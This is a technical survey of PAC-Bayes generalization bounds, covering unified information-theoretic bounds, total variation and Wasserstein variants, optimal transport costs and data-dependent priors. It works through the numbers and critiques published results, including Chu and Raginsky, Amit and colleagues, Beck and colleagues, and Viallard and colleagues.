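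### One lemma for both kinds

Chu and Raginsky (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, derive both kinds of bound from one change of measure. Its core is an inequality between non-negative numbers,

xy ≤ √2·x·√log(1 + x) + exp(y²) − 1.

For x, take the density ratio r(w) between the posterior and a fixed reference P. For y, take |gen(w,S)| divided by σ√(6/n). Averaging over w drawn from P turns the left side into the posterior average of y, because x converts an average under P into one under the posterior. The last two terms do not involve the posterior, and their average over samples is at most 1 for a σ-sub-Gaussian loss. Averaging over samples therefore gives

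E|gen(W,S)| ≤ σ√(12/n)·(E√log(1 + r(W)) + 1).

For the tail, they use a close variant of the inequality that keeps the logarithm of E_P[exp(y²)], and apply Markov's inequality to that exponential moment. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q|gen(W,S)| ≤ σ√(24/n)·(E_Q√log(1 + r(W)) + 1 + √log(2/δ)).

The two results differ only in how they treat the term that depends on the sample. The tail bound has no log n, because its proof gives the squared gap a smaller coefficient than the classical proof does, so the exponential moment stays bounded as n grows, but its constants are larger. For n = 10,000, a loss in [0,1], 10 nats and δ = 0.05, the expected bound is 0.075, compared with 0.023 for Xu and Raginsky's bound on the absolute gap, and the tail bound is 0.15, compared with 0.033 for the classical PAC-Bayes bound.

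If the algorithm ignores its data, r is 1 everywhere and both bounds still contain a term of order 1/√n. Chu and Raginsky note that this is unavoidable, since the absolute gap includes sampling noise. For the signed gap, they pair draws from the posterior with draws from the reference and bound the difference. This bound is exactly zero for an algorithm that ignores its data.

### What the prior has to contain

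A bound that holds for the sample at hand is useful only if it is small, which depends on the prior. *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) studies the smallest guarantee that any posterior can reach for a given prior. For most known PAC-Bayes bounds, this guarantee depends only on the distribution of the empirical risk when we draw hypotheses from the prior. The model's dimension, its architecture and the geometry of its weights affect the guarantee only through that distribution.

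A PAC-Bayes bound can guarantee a much lower risk than the prior's. In one example, the prior gives equal weight to two classifiers, one with no errors on 500 examples and the other wrong on half of them. The prior's average risk is 0.25, but the PAC-Bayes guarantee for the best posterior is 0.062. By contrast, a plain Lipschitz argument adds to the empirical risk a penalty of 2L times the distance from a fixed predictor w_0. Moving a distance r lowers the empirical risk by at most L·r and raises the penalty by 2L·r, so the best guarantee is always at w_0. The same holds if W_1(Q,P) replaces the distance, so a training objective built this way would return the prior.

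Relative entropy does better because a prior spread over many hypotheses already contains good ones, and the posterior only has to concentrate on them. If good hypotheses have total prior mass q, restricting the prior to them costs log(1/q) nats. Even if they fit the training data perfectly, the linear bound with the best λ is √((log(1/q) + log(1/δ))/(2n)). To reach a guarantee G, the prior therefore needs

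q ≥ exp(−2nG²)/δ.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues find that guaranteeing 1.5% error from 60,000 examples at δ = 0.035 requires a prior that puts more than 5.3·10⁻¹² of its mass on predictors with less than 1.65% training error. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a model that guesses each label at random has a chance below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of doing that well. A prior that sorts the images perfectly into 20 clusters and then labels the clusters at random puts about 1.9·10⁻²⁰ of its mass on such predictors, which is also too little.

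That last failure is specific to the linear bound. Maurer's bound is much tighter when the empirical risk is near zero, and with the same 20 clusters it bounds the error at about 0.09%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds should require less of the prior. The comparison with random guessing still holds, though, because no choice of bound makes up for a mass of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Deep networks have no obvious prior that favours good predictors before any data is seen, so researchers often train the prior on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The prior must then already generalize well, and a small prior variance keeps the posterior close to the prior. The rest of the data could instead serve as an ordinary test set for the prior, which gave a better guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound in 13 of 14 published cases that Picard-Weibel and colleagues re-examined.

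In 2022, Lotfi and co-authors obtained tight bounds for deep networks with a prior that favours compressible networks and, unlike the usual priors, does not depend on the training data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit the tight bounds to the idea that compressible networks generalize, not to PAC-Bayes itself.

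## PAC-Bayes bounds that pay with uniform convergence, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, Amit and colleagues replaced the KL term of the classical PAC-Bayes bound with total variation or W_1, which stay finite even when the posterior puts mass where the prior has none and KL is infinite. Their bound still holds with high probability over the sample and for all posteriors at once, but it needs uniform convergence, meaning a bound on the generalization gap that holds simultaneously for every hypothesis in the class.

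### A change of measure for one class of functions

The classical proof applies Donsker–Varadhan to f(w) = 2(n−1)·g(w)², where g(w) is the positive part of the generalization gap. This gives E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log ξ(S), where ξ(S) = E_P[exp(f)] exceeds n/δ with probability at most δ over the draw of S.

Amit and colleagues change only this step. Let F be a class of test functions that contains f, and let d_F(Q,P) be the largest difference in mean between Q and P over F. By definition,

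E_Q[f] ≤ d_F(Q,P) + E_P[f].

By Jensen's inequality, E_P[f] ≤ log E_P[exp(f)] = log ξ(S). The rest of the classical proof then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

gen(Q,S) ≤ √((d_F(Q,P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n−1))).

Donsker–Varadhan holds for any function, so the KL bound requires no knowledge of how the gap varies over hypotheses. The new inequality holds only for functions in F, so F must contain f. For a loss in [0,1], all we know at first is that f lies between 0 and 2(n−1). If F contains every such function, d_F is 2(n−1)·TV(Q,P), the factor n−1 cancels, and the bound is about √TV however much data we have. A bound that improves with n needs a smaller class, which requires proving that the gap is small or varies slowly. The class may depend on the sample, because the inequality compares Q and P with the sample held fixed.

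### The total variation bound

Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies |gen(w,S)| ≤ u(n,δ). Then f lies between 0 and 2(n−1)u², and its mean changes by at most 2(n−1)u²·TV(Q,P) between P and Q. Giving half of δ to the uniform convergence bound and half to the template yields

gen(Q,S) ≤ √(u(n,δ/2)²·TV(Q,P) + log(2n/δ)/(2(n−1))).

For classification with the 0-1 loss, u can be c·√((VC + log(1/δ))/n), where VC is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and c is a universal constant. Amit and colleagues know of no published value for c, and the versions with explicit constants have an extra factor of log n. The calculations below set c = 1.

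When Q and P are disjoint, the TV distance is 1 and the bound is roughly u, the uniform convergence bound. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a VC dimension of 1,000, the bound is 0.318, compared with 0.317 for uniform convergence alone. When Q = P, only the sampling term is left, and the bound is 0.025 with the same values.

Between these extremes the bound shrinks like the square root of TV, and the square root comes from squaring the gap. The KL proof squares the gap to avoid tuning λ, but with an integral probability metric there is no λ to tune, because both sides of the inequality scale with f. We can therefore apply it to the gap itself, which lies between −u and u:

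gen(Q,S) ≤ gen(P,S) + 2u·TV(Q,P).

The prior is fixed before the sample, so gen(P,S) is ordinary sampling noise and Hoeffding's inequality limits it. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

gen(Q,S) ≤ 2u(n,δ/2)·TV(Q,P) + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The table compares the two bounds for the same n, δ and VC dimension. The gap never exceeds u when the uniform convergence bound holds, so the last column stops at 0.317.

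| TV(Q,P) | Squared gap (Amit and colleagues) | Gap itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.317 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.317 |

The linear version is smaller when TV is below about 0.2. For example, a posterior that samples from a continuous prior 99% of the time and uses one trained classifier the other 1% has a TV of 0.01 from the prior but an infinite KL.

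Total variation helps much less when the two distributions are Gaussians with the same covariance, the usual choice for neural networks. It falls below 0.9 only when the KL is below 5.4 nats. At 5.4 nats and n = 10,000, the classical bound is already 0.03 for any VC dimension, while the TV bound is only about 5% below u.

For a large model with a VC dimension of 10⁶ and n = 50,000, u² is about 20, so the bound is vacuous unless TV is below 0.05. For Gaussians with standard deviation σ in each weight, this means that the whole vector of a million weights can move by at most σ/8. At that distance, the KL is 0.008 nats and the classical bound is 0.012. Since the gap can't exceed 1, we can replace u by 1 here, but the bound is then about √TV, which is 0.22 at TV = 0.05 and does not improve with more data.

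The same replacement works in Maurer's version of the bound. For N classifiers and the 0-1 loss, Amit and colleagues obtain

kl(R̂(Q,S)‖R(Q)) ≤ (log(4N/δ)·TV(Q,P) + log(4√n/δ)) / n.

With a million classifiers, n = 10,000, zero empirical risk and TV = 1, this bound limits the population risk to 0.27%, while the square-root form gives 3.9%.

### The Wasserstein bound

For W_1, the test functions have limited slope instead of limited size. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the squared gap is K-Lipschitz in w under a metric ρ. The template then gives

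gen(Q,S) ≤ √(K·W_1(Q,P) + log(2n/δ)/(2(n−1))).

An L-Lipschitz loss does not make K small. The gap is then 2L-Lipschitz and the squared gap 4L-Lipschitz. That constant does not depend on n, while the bound only shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate if K is of order 1/n. Writing the difference of squares as a product shows what is missing:

gen(w,S)² − gen(w′,S)² = (gen(w,S) − gen(w′,S))·(gen(w,S) + gen(w′,S)).

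Uniform convergence bounds the sum by 2u. The difference is at most v·ρ(w,w′), where v is the steepest slope of the gap over the class. If the slopes also converge uniformly, v, like u, is of order 1/√n, so K = 2uv is of order 1/n. Amit and colleagues work this out for finite classes and for linear regression.

For N hypotheses, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the difference in loss between each pair, and a union bound covers all pairs. In the theorem, K = 8L·log(4N/δ)/n. Under the discrete metric, W_1 equals TV and L is 1, so this coefficient is comparable to the one in the total variation bound, log(4N/δ)/(2n). It is 16 times larger, so the Wasserstein bound is smaller only if L·W_1 is below TV/16.

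Neither bound can be tighter than a plain union bound unless the number of hypotheses N is more than twice the number of examples n, because the term log(2n/δ)/(2(n−1)) alone exceeds the union bound's log(N/δ)/(2n) whenever N ≤ 2n. Even for the random classifiers, where N = 1,000 and n = 100, the total variation bound for the best classifier is 0.31, compared with 0.27 for the classical PAC-Bayes bound and 0.22 for the union bound. Drawing at random from the ten best classifiers lowers the total variation distance only from 0.999 to 0.99, and the bound is still 0.31.

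In the linear regression case, the inputs x lie in a ball of radius r, the targets y lie in [−1,1], the weights w lie in a ball of radius 1/r, and the loss is (w·x − y)²/4. The gap is then quadratic in w, and its coefficients are the sampling errors in the averages of y², yx and xxᵀ. If all three errors are small, the gap and its gradient are small for every w at once. In d dimensions, Amit and colleagues find u of order √(d/n) and v of order r·√(d/n), up to logarithms. Since r·W_1 is at most 2, the bound is at worst of the same order as a uniform convergence bound.

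### A simulation with point masses

Amit and colleagues evaluated the regression bound on synthetic data with d = 10. They drew inputs from a ball of radius 0.1, computed targets from a hidden vector of length at most 0.1 plus uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, and used Gaussian priors centred at zero. In two set-ups, they trained the posterior mean to minimize the KL bound. In the third, the prior and posterior were single points, and they minimized the Wasserstein bound. The table gives the resulting bounds on the population risk for n = 100, averaged over ten runs. The empirical risk is 0.021 in every case.

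| Prior and posterior width | Uniform convergence | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.001 | 6.62 | 0.39 | 2.27 |
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | 6.62 | 1.58 | 0.76 |
| Both zero | 6.62 | undefined | 0.32 |

With the wider prior, only the KL bound is below 1. With the narrow prior, the KL rises to 472 nats and the Wasserstein bound is smaller than the KL bound. When the prior and posterior are point masses at two distinct points, the KL is infinite, but the Wasserstein bound is 0.32, or 0.18 with 400 examples. So a PAC-Bayes argument can give a meaningful guarantee for a deterministic predictor without added noise.

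The posterior had almost nothing to learn in this simulation, though. The hidden vector changes the target by at most 0.01, so always predicting zero, the prior's centre, comes within 0.000025 of the best possible risk. The noise alone contributes 0.0208, which is exactly the reported test risk in all three set-ups. The reported bounds also show how little the posterior moved. In the first two rows they match a W_1 that comes entirely from the difference in widths (0.028 and 0.0028), and in the last row they imply a distance of about 0.0003 between the two points. The simulation therefore compares the formulas near Q = P, and does not test whether a posterior can move far enough to fit real structure before the Wasserstein term makes the bound useless. With K at about 175, a distance of 0.006 already pushes the bound above 1.

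### Thresholds on a line

Part of the motivation for these bounds is that the KL bound fails on a very easy problem. The problem is to learn a classifier that labels the integers from 1 to N, giving −1 to every integer up to some threshold k and +1 to every larger one. Any algorithm that returns a threshold consistent with the data needs fewer than 50 examples to reach an error below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however large N is.

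Livni and Moran proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) that the KL bound cannot establish this. For every algorithm, sample size and number B, there is a distribution, with labels that some threshold fits perfectly, on which, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either the KL exceeds B or the population risk exceeds 1/4. The same distribution works for every prior, even one that depends on the distribution.

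No single distribution is a counterexample for every algorithm, so the proof has to construct one for each algorithm. If we knew the distribution in advance, we could pick 100 thresholds that cut it into pieces of 1% each, build an algorithm that returns only those thresholds, and use a uniform prior over them. The KL would never exceed log 100, or 4.6 nats.

Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure, to find a large set of integers on which the algorithm's output depends, up to a small error, only on the order of the training points and their labels. They then take the uniform distribution on that set, labelled by its middle threshold. The predictions of an algorithm that learns this distribution must switch from mostly −1 to mostly +1 at one of the training points. If that point moves between its neighbours while the others stay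 fixed, the switch moves with it, so each position produces a different posterior. No single prior can be close to all of these posteriors, and the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of available positions.

For example, an algorithm can learn a threshold by returning the largest training point labelled −1. When it is trained on n = 10,000 points drawn uniformly from N integers and labelled by the middle threshold, the average KL with the best possible prior is about 1 + log(N/n). For 64-bit integers, the KL is 36 nats and the classical PAC-Bayes bound is 0.049. For N = 10⁹⁰⁰⁰, the KL is about 20,700 nats and the bound exceeds 1. The algorithm's average error is about 0.0001 in both cases.

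For general algorithms, the theorem is much weaker than this example. It only shows that the sample size must grow at least like log* N, the number of times one must take the logarithm of N to reach 1 or less. With base 2, log* N is at most 5 for every N up to 2^65536. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence perhaps the biggest caveat of their result, and leave open whether a clever algorithm could come close to this lower bound. According to the meta-review of their paper, *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (NeurIPS 2020), they told reviewers that a tighter bound of Maurer's type can also fail, and that the result extends to any class containing the one-dimensional classifiers, such as linear classifiers in many dimensions.

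The total variation bound avoids the problem because thresholds have VC dimension 1 for every N. With n = 10,000 it is at most 0.033, even when the posterior and the prior are disjoint. But the uniform convergence bound u alone gives 0.020, so the PAC-Bayes part contributes nothing here. We could also cap the KL bound by computing it and u at confidence δ/2 each and taking the smaller. A TV bound improves on this minimum only when TV is well below 1 and the KL is very large, as with the mixture of a continuous prior and one trained classifier.

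### Any transport cost

Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace the metric with a general cost c(w,w′) for moving mass from w to w′. Let OT_c(Q,P) be the least average cost over all couplings. For a loss in [0,1], they assume that almost every sample satisfies

gen(w,S)² − gen(w′,S)² ≤ C_n·c(w,w′) for all w and w′,

and conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q for which the average cost is finite,

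gen(Q,S) ≤ √(C_n·OT_c(Q,P) + log(n/δ)/(2(n−1))).

Their proof replaces Donsker–Varadhan with Kantorovich duality, which generalizes the duality behind W_1. It needs only the easy direction of that duality. For any coupling of X ~ Q and Y ~ P, averaging the assumption over the pair shows that the mean of the squared gap under Q exceeds its mean under P by at most C_n·E[c(X,Y)]. Minimizing over couplings reduces this bound to C_n·OT_c(Q,P), and the rest of the proof is the same as the classical one.

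A general cost adds less than it seems to, because the assumption must hold for every pair of hypotheses and therefore along every chain of them. Suppose the cost is the squared distance and the weights fill a ball. Moving from w to w′ in k equal steps has 1/k of the cost of moving directly, and k can be arbitrarily large, so the squared gap would have to be the same everywhere. For any symmetric cost, we can replace c(w,w′) by the total cost of the lowest-cost chain from w to w′. This new cost never exceeds c and obeys the triangle inequality, so apart from technical conditions it is a metric, and the Wasserstein bound of Amit and colleagues under that metric is no larger than the bound under c.

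Beck and colleagues mainly study transport costs that are concave functions φ of the distance ρ, such as √ρ or 1 − exp(−ρ), which grow more slowly at larger distances. Each φ(ρ) is itself a metric, so the resulting distance is W_1 with φ(ρ) in place of ρ. In their theorem for linear regression with squared loss, the plain distance φ(ρ) = ρ always gives the smallest bound. This is because, for weights of length at most B, the coefficient contains the factor 2B/φ(2B), and a concave φ satisfies ρ ≤ φ(ρ)·2B/φ(2B) for every distance up to 2B.

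The regression theorem does improve on the earlier one in that neither u nor v depends on d. Beck and colleagues measure the error in the average of xxᵀ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and this error shrinks like 1/√n regardless of the dimension. The constants from their lemma are also far smaller. In the simulation with 100 examples, they lower the uniform convergence limit from 6.62 to 0.41 and the Wasserstein limits from 2.27, 0.76 and 0.32 to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.23. Even with the wider prior, the Wasserstein bound is now below the KL bound of 0.39.

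For total variation, Beck and colleagues take u from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses in a class can correlate with random signs on the training examples. If ℛ is its average over samples, then u(n,δ) = 2ℛ + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), which can be small even when the VC dimension is huge. For linear predictors with weights and inputs of length at most 1 and a 1-Lipschitz loss, a textbook result bounds ℛ by 1/√n for any number of weights. With n = 50,000, u(n,δ/2) is 0.016, compared with 4.5 when computed from a VC dimension of a million. But the guarantee then comes almost entirely from the limit on the length of the weights, which leaves little for the factor TV(Q,P) to improve.

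### The rate for W_p

Beck and colleagues also prove a bound for the Wasserstein distance of order p, which uses ρ^p as the transport cost. They assume that the loss changes by at most G·ρ(w,w′)^p between any two hypotheses w and w′. When p > 1 and the hypotheses form a ball or any other convex set of weights, the chain argument again shows that only losses constant in w satisfy this assumption. The theorem then covers only classes with gaps between the hypotheses, such as finite grids.

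The bound also falls slowly with n. Its coefficient is

c·G·J/√n + G·√(2 log(1/δ)/n),

where c is an unspecified constant and J ≥ 1 measures the richness of the class. This coefficient multiplies W_p(Q,P)^p inside the square root, so the bound falls only like n^(−1/4). With p = 1, c = J = G = 1, δ = 0.05 and W_1 = 0.1, it is 0.064 for n = 10,000 and 0.019 for a million examples. A hundred times more data reduces it by a factor of 3.4, where a 1/√n rate would give 10.

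The loss of rate comes from the product in the difference of squares. The proof shows that the slope of the gap is of order 1/√n, but bounds the gap itself by a constant. A variant in the supplement does the reverse, with a gap of order 1/√n (up to logarithms) and a constant slope. Using both limits at once would restore a coefficient of order 1/n. So would applying the slope limit to the gap without squaring it, as in the total variation case:

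gen(Q,S) ≤ v·W_1(Q,P) + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

For the same numbers, this is 0.017 with 10,000 examples and 0.0017 with a million.

### Where transport beats relative entropy

Beck and colleagues compare the distances by putting each into the same form of bound. Their synthetic problem is a regression whose two weights lie on a finite grid between −1 and 1, and the prior and posterior are discretized Gaussians. All the bounds shrink at a similar rate as n grows. When they move the prior away from the posterior, the KL rises steeply, but its bound often remains competitive because the transport distances are multiplied by a larger coefficient. When they narrow both Gaussians, the KL bound is tighter at first, but the transport bounds become tighter as the Gaussians narrow further.

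That last result is partly a numerical artifact. For standard deviations of 0.05 and below, the computed KL is infinite only because of floating-point overflow, as the paper acknowledges. The exact KL between two Gaussians with standard deviation 0.05 and centres a distance of 1 apart is 200 nats, which gives a classical bound of 0.10 for n = 10,000. More concave costs generally did better in this experiment, unlike in the regression theorem. The experiment uses a power of the capped absolute error as its loss instead of the squared error. This loss can change very quickly near zero error, so it fits a concave cost better.

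Another experiment, on census income data, has a genuine support mismatch. It uses 200 pretrained linear classifiers and a prior that puts all its weight on the best few, so the KL is infinite if the posterior gives weight to any of the others. This is easy to prevent in a finite class, because mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the prior limits the KL to log(200/0.01), or 9.9 nats.

The remaining experiment classifies handwritten threes and fives from the Pendigits dataset. Beck and colleagues train a small neural network on 40% of the data, freeze it as a feature extractor, and learn a linear classifier on top. The prior is a Gaussian centred at weights trained on the same 40%. The posterior has the same width, and its centre moves along the line from the prior's centre at t = 0 through weights trained on another 30% at t = 1, ending at t = 1.5. The KL grows like t² and W_1 like t.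 The KL bound is tighter for small t, and the transport bounds are tighter from about t = 0.8.

All the transport bounds in this comparison take their coefficient from the VC dimension. But as Beck and colleagues explain in their supplement, the VC dimension limits the size of the generalization gap, not how fast the gap changes with the weights, so on its own it justifies only the total variation bound. If the experiment uses the 0-1 loss, as the VC coefficient suggests, the gap jumps as the weights change, and their theorems do not cover the other transport costs.

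With c = 1, the total variation bound crosses the KL bound roughly where the KL reaches twice the VC dimension. With ten or more features, that KL is above 20 nats, and two Gaussians of equal width that far apart have a total variation distance above 0.99. At that distance, the total variation bound is practically the same as the uniform convergence bound, which does not depend on the posterior.

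## Wasserstein PAC-Bayes bounds that need only a Lipschitz loss, 2023 to 2026

The bounds of Amit and colleagues and of Beck and colleagues shrink with n only if the generalization gap, or its slope, is small for every hypothesis at once. *Learning via Wasserstein-Based High Probability Generalisation Bounds* (Viallard, Haddouche and colleagues, 2023) drops that requirement and assumes only that the loss is L-Lipschitz in w and has a bounded second moment. However, the coefficient of its Wasserstein term does not shrink with n. The bound is still usable because its priors can depend on part of the data, and so can be close to the posterior.

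### Splitting the sample

Divide S into K parts S_1, …, S_K of sizes n_1, …, n_K. For each part, choose a prior P_i that may depend on all the other parts but not on S_i, for instance by training on everything outside S_i. Suppose that the loss is non-negative and L-Lipschitz in w, and that E[ℓ(W,Z)²] ≤ 1 when W comes from any of the priors and Z is a fresh example. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

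gen(Q,S) ≤ Σ (2L·n_i/n)·W_1(Q,P_i) + Σ √(2n_i·log(K/δ))/n.

The proof starts with duality. Let G_i(w) = n_i·R(w) − Σ ℓ(w,z), with the sum over the examples z in S_i. These K functions add up to n·gen(w,S), and each has slope at most 2L·n_i, because the population risk and every single loss have slope at most L. Hence

E_Q[G_i] ≤ 2L·n_i·W_1(Q,P_i) + E_{P_i}[G_i].

This holds for every sample and every Q, and the last term does not involve Q.

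It remains to bound the noise under the prior. For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. Setting x = λℓ(w,Z) and averaging over Z gives, for every fixed w and λ > 0,

E[exp(λ(R(w) − ℓ(w,Z)) − λ²E[ℓ(w,Z)²]/2)] ≤ 1.

Multiplying these factors together, one example of S_i at a time, and averaging the product over w drawn from P_i gives a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever exceeding 1/δ. If each part gets a failure probability of δ/K, taking logarithms and using Jensen's inequality gives E_{P_i}[G_i] ≤ log(K/δ)/λ + λn_i/2. With the best λ, the right-hand side is √(2n_i·log(K/δ)). Adding up the parts and dividing by n gives the bound.

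The proof uses Ville's inequality, which covers all sample sizes at once. But the best λ depends on n_i, so the final bound holds for only one sample size, and Markov's inequality would have been enough.

A second moment suffices because the bound only limits how far the population risk can exceed the empirical risk. That gap is large when the empirical risk is unusually low, and a non-negative loss cannot fall far below its mean, however heavy its upper tail. The moment condition also applies only to the priors, because after duality only they need a concentration argument. Viallard and colleagues point out that earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for heavy-tailed losses implicitly needed the condition for every posterior. Their companion theorem for losses that can be negative replaces the second moment with variances under the priors. These variances depend on the unknown P_Z, so computing the bound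 requires upper limits on them.

### How many parts

With equal parts the bound becomes

gen(Q,S) ≤ (2L/K) Σ W_1(Q,P_i) + √(2K·log(K/δ)/n).

For a loss in [0,1], McDiarmid's inequality halves the second term.

With K = 1, the only prior is data-free, and the Wasserstein term is 2L·W_1(Q,P). This is a high-probability version of Wang and colleagues' full-sample bound, and it also lacks the 1/√n factor, which is a defect. If L = 1 and the posterior is at W_1 distance 0.5 from the prior, the bound exceeds 1 whether there are ten thousand examples or ten million.

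To illustrate the effect of data-dependent priors, suppose the data points are vectors of length at most 1, in any dimension. The loss is half the distance, ½‖w − z‖, so it lies in [0,1] and has Lipschitz constant L = 1/2. The algorithm returns the sample mean, and P_i is a point mass at the mean of the data outside S_i. The distance between these two means is 1/K times the distance between the mean of S_i and the mean of the remaining data, and is at most 1/√(n(K−1)) on average. For K = 1, the prior is a point mass at the origin. The table assumes a true mean of length 0.5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

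| K | Noise term, second moment at most 1 | Noise term, loss in [0,1] | Average Wasserstein term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.019 | at most 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.077 | at most 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.390 | 0.195 | at most 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 4.94 | 2.47 | at most 0.0001 |

Two parts give the smallest total here, 0.029. Using more parts brings the priors closer to the posterior, but the noise grows like the square root of the number of parts K, because the proof bounds the noise of each part separately and adds the results. Viallard and colleagues suggest K = √n as a compromise. The noise term then falls only like n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, from 0.39 at 10,000 examples to 0.14 at a million.

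The number of weights does not appear in the table. KL is infinite between these point masses, while the Wasserstein term depends only on the total variance of the data. This is a best case for the bound, because leaving out half the data barely moves a sample mean. For other algorithms there is no general rate. Viallard and colleagues show that the distance goes to zero for Gibbs distributions with a fixed β on a compact set of hypotheses, since the distributions computed from S and from S without S_i approach the same limit, but their argument gives no rate of convergence.

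They also recover a rate for K = 1 when there are only N hypotheses. A union bound over all pairs replaces the coefficient 2L with L·√(2 log(4N²/δ)/n). For a million hypotheses and n = 10,000, the new coefficient is 0.08L, which is 25 times smaller, but the improvement again comes from uniform convergence.

### Cross-validation gives as much

Training on all but one part and testing on the part left out is ordinary cross-validation, so we can compare the two directly. Let CV be the average loss of each P_i on its own part S_i, weighted by n_i/n, and let D be the average of W_1(Q,P_i) with the same weights. The empirical risk on S_i is L-Lipschitz, so R̂(Q,S) ≥ CV − L·D. The guarantee for Q is therefore

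R̂(Q,S) + 2L·D + noise ≥ CV + L·D + noise.

The same proof shows that CV + noise bounds the population risk of the mixture that draws a hypothesis from the prior P_i with probability n_i/n. Picard-Weibel and colleagues observe that the theorem therefore cannot give any posterior a better guarantee than this mixture already has.

Cross-validation can also bound the risk of Q itself. The population risk is L-Lipschitz too, so the risk of Q is at most CV + L·D + noise, which never exceeds the theorem's guarantee for the same Q. In the example with K = 2, this bound adds 0.024 to the cross-validation error, while the theorem adds 0.029 to the empirical risk. I would therefore judge the theorem more by the training method it suggests than by the guarantees it gives.

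### Training a single predictor

Between two point masses, W_1 is simply the distance between the points, so Q can be a single weight vector w and each prior a single vector w_i. A KL objective cannot do this, because its penalty is infinite for any two distinct points. Viallard and colleagues minimize

R̂(w,S) + ε Σ (n_i/n)·‖w − w_i‖.

Training has two stages. The first trains K predictors by SGD, leaving the examples of S_i out of every batch that updates w_i. The second trains w on all the data, with the penalty pulling it towards the K predictors. Both stages use a margin loss because the 0-1 loss has no useful gradient. The margin loss penalizes every wrong label whose score isn't far enough below the right label's.

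In the theorem, the penalty has coefficient ε = 2L. Viallard and colleagues take L = 1/2, which makes the coefficient 1, but they train with ε = 1/n or 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, the penalty is then 10,000 or 100 times weaker than in the theorem. Some weakening is unavoidable, because training with K = 1 and the full penalty would return the prior, but the weakened objective is no longer a bound on the risk.

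The experiments use 13 classification datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and 11 from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly tabular data. They train on half of each dataset and test on the other half. The models are linear classifiers and fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 600 units, and K is 0.2√n. The main baseline minimizes the empirical risk without a penalty.

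Viallard and colleagues report a lower test error than the baseline on 11 datasets for linear models and on 9 for networks. Both counts include two ties, so the error is strictly lower on 9 and 7 datasets. They also use the better of the two values of ε for each dataset. The table gives the networks' test errors on six datasets, and every penalty has a weight of 1/√n. The weight-decay results come from Viallard and colleagues' appendix, and the column for K = 1 penalizes the distance from the random initialization.

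| Dataset | No penalty | Weight decay | K = 1 | K = 0.2√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.127 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| Satimage | 0.189 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.172 |
| Pendigits | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| Sensorless | 0.078 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.079 |
| Yeast | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.478 |

On MNIST, ordinary weight decay accounts for nearly all of the gain. Data-dependent priors clearly help on Satimage and Yeast. On Sensorless, the penalty stops the network from learning unless the priors depend on the data, and even then it does no better than having no penalty. No single K is best across the datasets, and the tables have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

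The tables list training and test errors but no values of the bounds, so they do not show whether the bounds were non-vacuous. The first version of the paper said that tuning K leads to non-vacuous bounds in practice, but the final version dropped this claim. For MNIST, n is 35,000 and K is 37, so the noise term is 0.12. The Wasserstein term depends on how far w ended up from the priors, which the paper does not report. For linear models, Viallard and colleagues prove that L is at most 2, so an average distance of 0.25 would already add 1 to the bound. For networks, they prove only that a finite L exists when the weights are bounded.

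### Examples that arrive one at a time

The online version of the theorem allows a new posterior Q_i for every example and a prior P_i that depends only on the examples before it. Let R_i(w) be the expected loss of w on Z_i given the earlier examples. The examples need not be independent. Under a similar moment condition, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sequence of posteriors satisfies

(1/n) Σ E_{Q_i}[R_i(W) − ℓ(W,Z_i)] ≤ (2L/n) Σ W_1(Q_i,P_i) + √(2 log(1/δ)/n).

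The noise term no longer contains K. Because no prior depends on future data, all n terms belong to one supermartingale, and the proof does not need a union bound.

If each Q_i is a point mass and P_i is a point mass at the previous hypothesis, the sum of distances is the length of the path the weights travel. The bound is useful only if this length grows more slowly than n. If L = 1 and step i has length 1/√i, the path length is about 200 after 10,000 examples, and the Wasserstein term is 0.04.

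This theorem also improves the batch bound. The duality step works for any posteriors, so we can use the same Q at every step, even one that depends on the whole sample. For independent examples, the left-hand side is then gen(Q,S), and the noise term is 0.024 for n = 10,000 even though there are n priors. In the sample mean example, let P_i be a point mass at the mean of the first i − 1 examples. The early priors are poor, but there are few of them, so the average distance is at most about 1.57/√n, or 0.016. The total is 0.040, compared with 0.048 for K = 2 with the same kind of noise term.

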